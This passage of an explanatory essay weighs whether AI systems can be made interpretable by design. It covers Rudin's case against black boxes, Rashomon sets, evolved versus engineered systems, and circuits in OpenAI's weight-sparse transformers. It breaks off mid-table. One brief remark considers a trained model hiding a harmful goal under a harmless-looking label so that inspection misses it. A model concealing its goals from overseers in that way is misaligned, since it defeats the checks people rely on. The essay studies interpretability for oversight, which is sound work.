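Restrictions have drawbacks in software too, because a language with this rule about loops can't express some programs that would always stop. They also prevent only the faults that somebody foresaw. For example, a badly written website may mix a visitor's text with its own database commands, so that the database runs whatever the visitor typed. Programmers can prevent this by always sending visitors' text separately from the commands, but that doesn't prevent other flaws.

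An ordinary neural network is like the unknown binary. Training gives it a good score but no known guarantee about how it works inside. The analogy is weaker for interpretable design. With the restricted language, a proof connects the restriction to the property the hospital wants, but nobody has proved that a network with few connections is legible, let alone safe. The engineering argument is therefore a reason to try such constraints, but experiments have to show whether they work.

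### Replacing black boxes

The best-known case for building interpretable models is about courts and hospitals rather than advanced AI. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of using a second model to explain an opaque one. An explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time.

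Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS learned a much shorter model from data, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person:

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences.

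Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the short model and COMPAS have similar error rates. The short model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them unseen, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

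COMPAS is weaker evidence than Rudin's other examples. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The three rules therefore didn't replace a complicated learned model. However, standard machine learning methods were only about as accurate as the simple ones at predicting arrests. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models did equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data.

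Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She makes the claim mainly for structured data, where every column already has a meaning, such as a person's age. For images, she describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks that researchers adapted to make it. People can follow the comparisons, but an ordinary network still has to convert the photograph into a form the last layer can compare.

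### Why a simple model may exist

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers an explanation for why three rules can match a much longer model, and it doesn't assume the world is simple. The statistician Leo Breiman used "Rashomon" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crime very differently.

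The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given kind whose error is within some tolerance of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 20 percent of the time and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 25 percent of the time. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models of that kind that are in the set.

Suppose there are 100,000 models, 1 percent of them are accurate, and 526 models chosen at random are simple. Each simple model has a 99 percent chance of not being accurate, so the chance that none of them is accurate is about 0.99<sup>526</sup>, or half a percent. A model that is both simple and accurate therefore almost certainly exists. If 5 percent of the models were accurate, 104 simple ones would be enough for the same confidence. If only 0.1 percent were accurate, it would take 5,156.

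Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, because simple models aren't a random selection. They could all be far from the good ones. A more realistic theorem uses two conditions instead:

1. Every good model has a simple model close to it, which means that their outputs are similar.
2. The error changes gradually, so models with similar outputs have similar errors.

Under these conditions, a simple model close to a very good one must be nearly as good. A larger Rashomon set can hold more separate regions of good models, each containing a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of polynomials, where a large enough region may include some of lower degree than the rest.

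Data often allow many good models because the data are noisy. Two people with the same age and record may differ in whether the police arrest them, for reasons the data don't record. A complicated model that fits these accidents will predict poorly for new people. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), analysts respond by switching to simpler kinds of model, a larger share of which are good, and may then find that an even simpler kind works. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that most real tables of data seem to allow many good models, but it is easy to construct data that allow very few.

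Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 public tabular datasets, most with 15 to 25 columns. They ran five standard methods on each, ranging from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, to random forests. They also estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees up to seven questions deep. Whenever the ratio was large, all five methods performed within about 5 percentage points of each other. The methods also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios, so a large ratio isn't necessary for similar performance.

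A "large" ratio in these tests was only about 10<sup>−37</sup> percent. If simple models were a random sample of all models, it would take more than 10<sup>39</sup> of them to make a good one likely. The calculation with 526 models therefore can't explain the results, and the explanation depends on simple models being close to good ones.

### What is missing for language models

The datasets contained no long passages of text, and Semenova and colleagues warn that their way of measuring the ratio may not suit images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a quick test they suggested for other data, which is to run many kinds of algorithm and see whether they perform similarly. Language does badly on this test, since no decision tree or logistic regression comes close to a large neural network at writing an essay or answering questions about one. A simple model could still exist,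 but the usual evidence for one is missing.

Many different neural networks can model language well. Developers who train the same architecture twice from different random weights usually get two networks that perform about equally well. However, all of these networks could be tangled. To apply the theorem, researchers would need a family of legible language models and a reason to think that at least one of them comes close to a good ordinary model. They would first have to define "legible". Counting rules works for a list of three rules, but there is no agreed measure for a model with a billion concepts.

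Noise also helps less with language. Text is noisy, since many words could follow "she opened the", but predicting it well requires a huge number of facts, which a model can't discard as noise. There is much less to learn from a person's age and criminal record, which is probably why three rules are enough.

Finally, a legible model is no use if training can't find it. CORELS depends on theorems about rule lists, and developers have no comparable theorems for large networks. For language models, then, the Rashomon argument is a reason to look for legible models, but it falls well short of showing that they are likely to exist.

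### Recent attempts with neural networks

Some researchers think the same approach can work for neural networks. In *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, Robinson (2026) interviews Bryon Aragam of the University of Chicago's business school, who says people can build a network as large as they like and still have "interpretability baked in from the beginning".

Aragam and three colleagues developed a training penalty that discourages circular reasoning. For example, a fire sets off a smoke alarm, and hearing the alarm is a sign of fire, so a model might use each to predict the other. The penalty makes the model choose one direction, but it can't by itself ensure that the choice is correct, since "alarms cause fires" contains no loop either. To determine the correct direction, researchers need other evidence, such as experiments in which someone deliberately changes one factor. Even without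 loops, a network with a billion one-way connections would still be hard to follow.

Aragam's more recent work adds a small "context module" to a trained model. The module translates what the model has learned into a handful of controls, such as one for colour, that people can adjust separately. He chose this approach because retraining a leading model could take months or years. The approach may make existing models easier to control, but it gives up much of what distinguishes interpretable design from working on a finished model.

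The company Guide Labs trained a language model, Steerling-8B, under interpretability constraints from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion parameters and uses a version of the concept bottleneck. Software labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model represents its internal state as the sum of the concepts' contributions and an unexplained remainder.

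Suppose the model is scoring "goal" as a possible next word, and football contributes 2.0, law 0.3 and the remainder 0.5, for a total of 2.8. Removing football at that point lowers the score by exactly 2.0, as the explanation predicts. An explanation of an ordinary model might predict the wrong effect, because the model's training never required the prediction and the actual effect to match.

Madsen and colleagues also use the abundance of good models to argue against explaining models after training. Two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same decision, so the explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. Their design keeps the list of concepts and the way contributions add up the same in every training run, even though the weights differ.

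They don't claim that people can understand the whole model. An ordinary network still determines how active each concept is, and a label can be incomplete. If a variable labelled "sports" also carried information about gender, the explanation would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but a reader would misunderstand why. This is Wentworth's problem with labels again, so even an exact sum can hide information. Madsen and colleagues report that the constraint reduces capability by a small, fixed amount, though this is a company's assessment of its own product.

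### Access and design

Design and access are separate advantages that neural networks have over brains. Access means that researchers can read, copy and alter every weight, and it doesn't make a network less capable. Designing a network to be understood, however, lowers its performance or requires extra computation, and often takes expert time as well.

A system can have either advantage without the other:

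| | Form that people can follow | Form that people can't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Full access** | The three-rule model | A dense network whose weights are available |
| **Little access** | COMPAS, if Rudin is right about it | A living brain |

Access has made some impressive research possible. Anthropic's researchers traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its concept for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate Austin. They also found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the researchers had probably found at most 3 percent. He is still willing to bet that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models. If he is right, access might be enough for many purposes without changing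 the design.

The distinction between access and design also affects how we should estimate the chance that an AI system will be opaque. People who base their estimate on brains should lower it, because AI researchers have full access to the systems they study and neuroscientists don't. That adjustment doesn't apply to an estimate based on past attempts to explain neural networks, since those researchers already had full access and often failed anyway. Neither brains nor most of those networks were designed to be understood, so such a design could be a reason to lower either estimate.

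### Grown or built?

The main objection to this argument is that developers don't really design neural networks. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who likes to say that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Ted Sumers, another Anthropic researcher, tells Robinson that making one is "much more like growing a plant than building a building". Developers choose the conditions in which a network grows, but its contents emerge by themselves. On this view, a network is more like a brain than a microprocessor, and talk of designing a network to be legible is misleading.

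Amodei's own version of the comparison suggests that design could make an AI system easier to inspect without determining exactly what develops inside it. He lists water, sunlight, a trellis and the species of plant as things a gardener controls. He thinks these determine roughly where a plant grows, but that its exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain. Yet a gardener who trains a pear tree flat against a wall can reach all the fruit without deciding where any of it grows.

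Interpretable design needs only this kind of control. In the three-colour example, developers could give the network a third unit and penalise overlap. Training would identify the colours and assign them to units, so the developers wouldn't have to do either. A reader could then examine each unit separately.

The example is an easy case because three separate colours fit neatly into three separate units. A language model's concepts may not divide so cleanly, and a constraint that suits some could split or merge others. A constraint on form also wouldn't stop training from producing a harmful goal. It would make the goal easier to find only if the model stored it in the intended form, rather than in a variable labelled as something harmless.

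## Point in dispute: is the line between evolved and engineered systems the right one?

The reply to the comparison with brains draws a line between evolved and engineered systems. If that is the right line, engineered systems should be fairly easy to explain and evolved ones hard. Exceptions on both sides suggest that a different line would better predict which systems are hard to explain.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

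A computer chip is the usual example of a complex system that people fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied one with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. The chip comes from an early Atari games console and has 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches. Another team had photographed the silicon and worked out every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor. They used the first ten seconds of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours".

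Neuroscientists often study a brain region by looking at what an animal can no longer do after that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for every transistor. They forced each one in turn to stay on, then checked whether the machine could still draw the first frame of each game. 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for exactly two, 186 for only one, and the rest for none.

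No transistor on the chip is specific to one game, though someone who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that some of those 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors make up simple parts that any program can use, such as adders, which add two numbers. A transistor can look specific to Donkey Kong because, of the three games, only that one happened to need it before the first frame, but a fourth game might need it too.

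The other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the equally real influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording compressed all the activity into six patterns, they recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it adds two numbers.

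The methods were at fault, since electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders and registers carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording also blame the methods. They suggest that it might have worked better to make the chip repeat a single operation while they damaged it, or to search for adders if they had known that it contained some.

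The second suggestion shows a limit of interpretable design. The chip's designers built it from parts with clear functions, but that was little help to someone who didn't know what kinds of parts to look for. Researchers who study neural networks also remove units and look for inputs that activate them. If a developer trained a legible network, researchers could miss its structure until someone guessed what kinds of parts it had.

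The experiment also weakens the evidence from brains. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain, but they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. The chip is smaller than most brains and has only one kind of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. If these methods can't explain the chip, their failure to explain a brain is weak evidence about whether the brain has an understandable organisation. Some of the opacity in the historical record may therefore come from poor tools, whether a system evolved or was engineered.

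### A chip without the designers' rules

The microprocessor and a brain differ in almost every way, so it is hard to tell which difference makes one of them easier to explain. A fairer comparison would keep the material the same and change only how it came to be arranged. Thompson (1997) describes an experiment close to this in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a 100-cell corner of a reprogrammable chip, which engineers normally configure as an ordinary digital circuit. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its four neighbours, and a string of 1,800 bits set what they all did.

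Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He allowed it no clock or outside parts for measuring time. This made the task hard, and many people thought it was impossible, because a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second and the tones repeat around 100,000 times more slowly.

He didn't design the circuit himself. An evolutionary algorithm did the following:

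1. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between them.
3. It copied the best string unchanged, and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, with high scorers more likely to be parents.
4. It repeated the process with the new set.

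By about the 4,100th generation the best circuit had no visible faults. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of its cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. One sent its own output to no other cell, yet fixing that output badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells act on their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic effects. Even a complete wiring diagram would therefore have left out part of the mechanism.

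An engineer would be very unlikely to produce such a circuit because, as Thompson explains, designing it on paper would require equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at each higher level. A clock is one such restriction, because it gives signals time to settle before the next step begins. The evolutionary algorithm needed no such restrictions because it only measured results. The circuit's output was cleanly digital because the score rewarded that, but the score did not depend on how the circuit worked inside.

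Thompson's explanation also suggests why engineered things are usually easy to understand. Engineers have to understand a design while they are making it, so they keep it simple enough to follow, which helps people who study it later. This reason for simplicity disappears when the design comes from a search that tries designs and scores them, even if people chose the materials, the task and the score. The tone circuit and neural networks are both human artefacts in the sense that people made those choices.

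### Order that nobody designed

Thompson's experiment can't show by itself that the missing restrictions caused the tangle. The circuit was designed by an evolutionary algorithm, without the restrictions a human designer would have used, so the tangle could come from either the evolutionary process or the lack of restrictions. Orderly evolved systems help to separate the two explanations.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that evolution should produce orderly systems surprisingly often. He illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when the phone rings he loses only the group he is working on.

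If there is a probability *p* of an interruption while adding each part, the average number of attempts needed to join *n* parts without a break is

(1/(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) / *p*

With *p* at 1 percent, Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts at adding a part to finish one watch. Hora has to complete 111 groups of ten, at between ten and eleven attempts each, so he needs about 1,200. These figures make Hora about 2,000 times as fast as Tempus, while Simon's rougher calculation makes him about 4,000 times as fast. Simon argues that complex things can form quickly from simpler things that are already stable. Systems that form this way will consist of parts within parts, although nobody planned them.

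Simon called many such systems *nearly decomposable*, meaning that they are modular but their parts still affect each other a little. He described a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room will be about equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough to describe temperatures throughout the building. Nearly decomposable systems are easier to understand because people can ignore most of the detail inside each part when they study how the parts affect each other.

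This seems to contradict the claim that evolved systems are opaque, but Simon saw that his own evidence might be biased. People may fail to notice or understand any complex systems that aren't arranged this way, so the known examples would look orderly even if many others weren't. He still thought that evolution favours such arrangements, and that this was at least half of the explanation. He also remarked that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong, specific interactions over great distances. Brains may therefore divide less neatly than the building does.

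Simon's argument also doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. It depends on stable groups of parts that survive interruptions, but training usually adjusts all of a network's weights together, and stopping partway doesn't undo the training already done.

Researchers have since used simulated evolution to look for other causes of order. Networks evolved under a fixed goal usually become tangled. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, even a network that starts out modular quickly gains connections that raise its fitness and make it less modular. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modules appear if the goal keeps changing and each new goal combines the same smaller problems differently. For example, a network might first have to report whether an image has an object on the left *and* the right, and later whether it has one on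 the left *or* the right. A network with a separate module for each side then has to change only how it combines their outputs.

It's unclear how much of nature's order this explains. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change, that it fails in some types of network, and that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way. An earlier finding that bacteria from more variable habitats had more modular metabolisms seemed to support the idea, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* disputes that link.

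Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler cause, the resources an animal needs to grow each nerve fibre, maintain it and supply it with energy. They evolved small networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contain an object. In one set of runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured shorter connections, though this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

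They measured modularity with a score called *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if the same connections were random. These are the results after 25,000 generations, with 50 runs of each kind:

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and cheap connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
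| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves the left half and one that solves the right | 0% | 39% |

In a separate test, networks that had mastered the "and" question had to learn the "or" question. The networks with less wiring took a median of 3 generations, and the others took 65.

These networks evolved by random change and selection, as Thompson's circuit did, but with continuous pressure on their form. Although that pressure had nothing to do with helping a reader, in about two runs out of five it produced a network in which a reader could identify one unit that detects objects on the left. Whether a system evolved is therefore a poor guide to how orderly it will be, unless one also knows what else selection favoured.

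The experiment is still a favourable case, since the task has only 256 possible images and divides into two halves. When Clune and colleagues switched to a task that needs all eight pixels at once, penalising connections still increased modularity, but by less. The penalty also seems to have helped the networks perform well by keeping them small, so that evolution had fewer connections to adjust. A language model has to store far more, so the same penalty could easily hurt its performance.

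In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that penalising connections makes simulated networks hierarchical as well as modular, the structure Simon thought would make a system understandable. However, real brains already face this pressure. Clune and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that evolution has minimised the total length of the wiring in nervous systems, yet people still can't explain how brains work. Anyone who expects AI systems to become understandable just because their connections are few or penalised needs to explain why the same pressure wasn't enough for brains.

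### Wiring maps of worms and flies

Brains may be hard to understand because they are too large and too hard to observe. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a useful test because it has only 302 neurons, each connected to a small fraction of the others. Researchers published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986, but people still can't use it to predict most of what a worm will do.

Part of the problem is that the map shows which neurons connect but not how each responds to its inputs. Jonas and Kording pointed out that researchers had no way to work out a neuron's response, including which chemicals it uses to signal, from its anatomy.

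Recent models of the fruit fly have done better by combining a wiring map with other information. In one project, researchers gave a simulated network the wiring of the fly's circuits for seeing motion, then trained it to detect motion in order to estimate the unknown properties of the neurons and their connections. Many of the simulated neurons responded much like their counterparts in a real fly. The wiring was very informative only when combined with knowledge of what the circuit was for.

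A network that predicts how a fly's neurons respond doesn't yet explain how the fly sees, because somebody still has to work out what the simulated neurons are doing. The microprocessor shows how large the gap between prediction and explanation can be. Jonas and Kording knew every connection in the chip and could simulate it exactly. Its wiring is also simpler than any brain's, since a transistor has only three terminals and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs. They still couldn't get from their recordings to an explanation of how the chip works.

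AI researchers have the same full access to a trained network, so they aren't missing data the way researchers studying the worm are. If a network with few connections is still hard to explain, missing data won't be the reason.

### Rewriting a virus

Biologists have also tried to make an evolved system easier to understand by redesigning it. They chose bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Bacteriophage genomes are short, but some have evolved to be so tightly packed that one stretch of DNA does two jobs.

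Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the same letters can have a second meaning if reading starts one letter later. The sequence ATGGCTA, for example, contains ATG and GCT when read from the first letter, but TGG and CTA when read from the second. In øX174, a virus that infects bacteria, the gene for the protein that breaks open the host lies entirely inside the gene for a protein that helps assemble new viruses. Like superposition in a neural network, this saves space but makes the parts harder to study separately, because changing a letter in one gene may also change the other. *A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived in yeast* describes a version of the genome from which researchers removed the overlaps.

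Chan, Kosuri and Endy (2005), in *Refactoring bacteriophage T7*, had earlier tried something similar with a larger phage. The natural T7 genome has 39,937 pairs of DNA letters. Few of its genes overlap, but the signal that tells the cell to start making one protein is often inside the gene for the previous protein, so an engineer who changed one gene could accidentally disturb the next. In programming, "refactoring" means reorganising code without changing what it does. In an earlier version, Chan, Kosuri and Endy (2004) described their aim as an engineered alternative that is "easier to study" and understand.

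*Rewriting the blueprint of life by synthetic genomics and genome engineering* describes how a team redesigned the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. The team listed the elements that matter during the virus's development, chose an exact DNA sequence for each, and then separated elements that overlapped. They called the design T7.1 and built two sections of it. The resulting virus could still infect bacteria, but simple tests suggested that it grew less well than the natural one. According to the project's page on OpenWetWare, a website where biologists share their work, the team had begun to evolve T7.1 to regain some of its lost fitness.

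The redesign was meant to change only the arrangement of the working elements, so some of what looked like clutter in the natural arrangement probably helped the virus grow. This is a small biological example of a system losing capability when it is made easier to understand. The redesign made the genome easier to read but not transparent, because researchers knew the function of only 35 of T7's 60 proteins. Separating the genes makes each protein easier to investigate, but doesn't reveal what the other 25 do.

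Other work on T7 suggests that even a well-studied virus is far from predictable. Researchers moved the gene for one of its key enzymes to three different places in the genome and used a model to predict how quickly each version would multiply. *Evolutionary reversion of live viral vaccines* reports that the predictions were only roughly right. In another experiment, researchers thought they knew why a rearranged T7 was slow and added a piece of DNA that should have fixed the problem, but it didn't work.

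A legible design may also not survive further optimisation, such as the planned evolution of T7.1. Selection for fast growth does not directly favour keeping a virus's genes apart. In the simulations with a fixed goal, networks that started out modular lost that structure as their fitness increased. But later optimisation need not undo everything that people have changed. Cecchini, Schmerer and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionarily Stable Attenuation by Genome Rearrangement in a Virus*, rearranged T7's genome in three ways to weaken it, then allowed the weakened viruses to evolve. The viruses recovered some fitness at first, but stayed weakened. Evolution works by small steps, and there may be no series of helpful steps back to the old arrangement.

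AI developers face a similar problem if they train a model to be legible and then continue training it on performance alone. The legible structure might survive because it is hard to undo, but they would have no guarantee of that unless they kept the legibility constraint in place until training ended.

### Where trained networks belong

It would be better to classify systems by what restricted their form while their details were still undecided than by whether they evolved or were engineered. Engineers needed to understand each part of the microprocessor as they designed it, which restricted its form. A penalty on connections restricted the more orderly of the simulated networks. Nothing comparable restricted Thompson's circuit. The refactored virus falls in between because people rewrote the arrangement of its genes only after its proteins had evolved.

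The kind of restriction matters as much as its timing. Brains evolved under continuous pressure to save wiring and are still opaque. The engineers' restrictions went much further. They also determined what each part does, which is the main reason an adder is easy to understand, and how each part may affect the others.

An ordinary dense network is closer to Thompson's evolved circuit than to the microprocessor, because training sets its details by scoring only its output. In 2017 Jonas and Kording grouped neural networks with human-engineered systems but called the more complex ones "completely opaque". The fact that people make these networks is therefore a weak reason to expect them to be understandable.

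However, a network has one important advantage over Thompson's circuit, because researchers who trace every connection have found every influence of one unit on another. The network's calculations are purely arithmetical, so units can't affect each other through the power supply or any other route missing from the diagram.

Training a network to have few connections would make it more like the simulated networks of Clune and colleagues. Developers could apply the restriction throughout training, which nobody could do for the virus, but they would still choose only the number of connections, and training would determine what each unit computes. Researchers would have to discover the network's equivalents of adders and registers without a designer to ask, although they could run it on a single narrow task for as long as they liked, as Jonas and Kording wished they could have done with their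 chip.

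## Point in dispute: does training with few connections produce models people understand?

Developers can limit how many connections a network has, and researchers at OpenAI have tested how much this helps people understand it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero, leaving few connections, and explained a few of the models' behaviours almost completely. Later experiments mostly support the claim that sparse models are easier to understand than dense ones, but they also revealed circuits that look clear yet give a false picture of the model.

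### How the sparse models work

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers, called *channels*, for each token, and each layer reads some channels and adds to others. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, which work on one token at a time. The others are *attention* layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention layer has several heads. A head computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for each token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current token.

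Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code by repeating two steps:

1. Adjust all the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions, as in ordinary training.
2. In each matrix (the table of weights that connects one set of units to the next), keep the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

If a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 were allowed only two nonzero weights, it would become 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. At the start of training, every weight could be nonzero. The permitted share then shrank steadily, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zero weight could become nonzero again if a later adjustment made it large enough. The models also had mild activation sparsity, with about 1 in 4 units active at a time.

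This constraint makes superposition harder. A neuron in a dense model can read a concept from a combination of hundreds of channels, but a neuron with a handful of connections can read only a handful of channels. Developers can also widen the model without adding nonzero weights, so more concepts can have their own units, like the third unit in the three-colour example.

### Searching for circuits

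To measure whether the models had become easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string, because Python uses different syntax to add to each.

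For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's *nodes* are individual neurons or channels that a layer reads from, writes to or uses for attention, and its *edges* are the nonzero weights between them. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

The search procedure gave every node a switch. Turning a node off meant fixing its activation at its average over the training text, which researchers call *mean ablation*, so that the node no longer carried any information about the particular input. The search then minimised

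task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

where λ is the penalty for an extra node, much like the penalty for an extra rule in CORELS. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 86 percent.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that was about equally good at predicting code in general. The sparse model's circuits were, on average across the tasks, roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

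They measured size in edges, which may exaggerate the difference. A circuit in a sparse model will usually have fewer edges than one with the same number of nodes in a dense model, because most of the possible connections are missing. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this effect in image classifiers after removing 70 or 90 percent of their weights. The circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as those in the original classifier, but no fewer nodes. Zhang removed the weights after training, and removed a smaller share than OpenAI did, so the experiment doesn't test sparse training. It is still a reason not to treat a low number of edges as proof that a model does something simpler.

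### What makes a circuit faithful

A circuit is *sufficient* for a task if the model can still do the task with every other node off. It is *necessary* if the model fails when only the circuit is off. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, express the two tests as ratios:

F = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

C = P(circuit removed) / P(full model)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the token it is supposed to produce. An ideal circuit has an F of 1 and a C of 0.

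In one example, a small model with sparse activations gave "eat" a probability of 98 percent after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons had an F of 0.95 and a C of 0.2, so the circuit alone would give "eat" about 93 percent, and the rest of the model would still give it about 20 percent. Neurons outside the circuit can evidently also help predict "eat", so the circuit doesn't fully explain the prediction.

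F, which Korznikov and colleagues call "faithfulness", measures only whether a circuit gives the same answer as the full model. The test of necessity also shows that the model depends on the circuit's nodes, but not what those nodes do. Jonas and Kording's experiment on the microprocessor was also a test of necessity, and it identified transistors that a game needed without showing what any of them did.

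*Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test with two conditions. If two activations of a node mean the same thing under an explanation, swapping them should not change performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any other it has on ordinary training text should not change performance either. Mean ablation is an easier version of the second condition because the only replacement is the average activation.

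Gao and colleagues' circuits could still perform their tasks when the rest of the model was mean-ablated, and removing the circuits severely damaged performance. But the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, its second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation test.

### A circuit small enough to draw

The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hi`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The circuit works as follows:

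1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. The query at the last token is practically constant, so the head always looks for an opening quotation mark.
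3. The head copies the value it finds there to the last token. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

With simplified numbers, the keys and values are:

| Token | Key | Value if the mark is double | Value if the mark is single |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening bracket and quotation mark | 1 | +1 | −1 |
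| `hi` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they explained by hand, and checked their descriptions by changing individual activations. For example, to check that the query is constant, they fixed it at one value across all the training text. This raised the model's overall loss less than a fifth as much as removing the query did.

The circuit's main components are the two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network. This circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 could matter for other text. Some of the circuit's nodes had exactly the same meaning everywhere in the training text, but others didn't. The explanation is therefore very good for this task, but it doesn't fully describe what the components do.

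### An explanation that predicted mistakes

Python programmers write lists in square brackets and often put lists inside other lists. In another task, the model has to produce either one closing bracket or two. One attention head measures how deeply nested the list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second head applies a threshold to this average, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above it.

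An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes | Correct |
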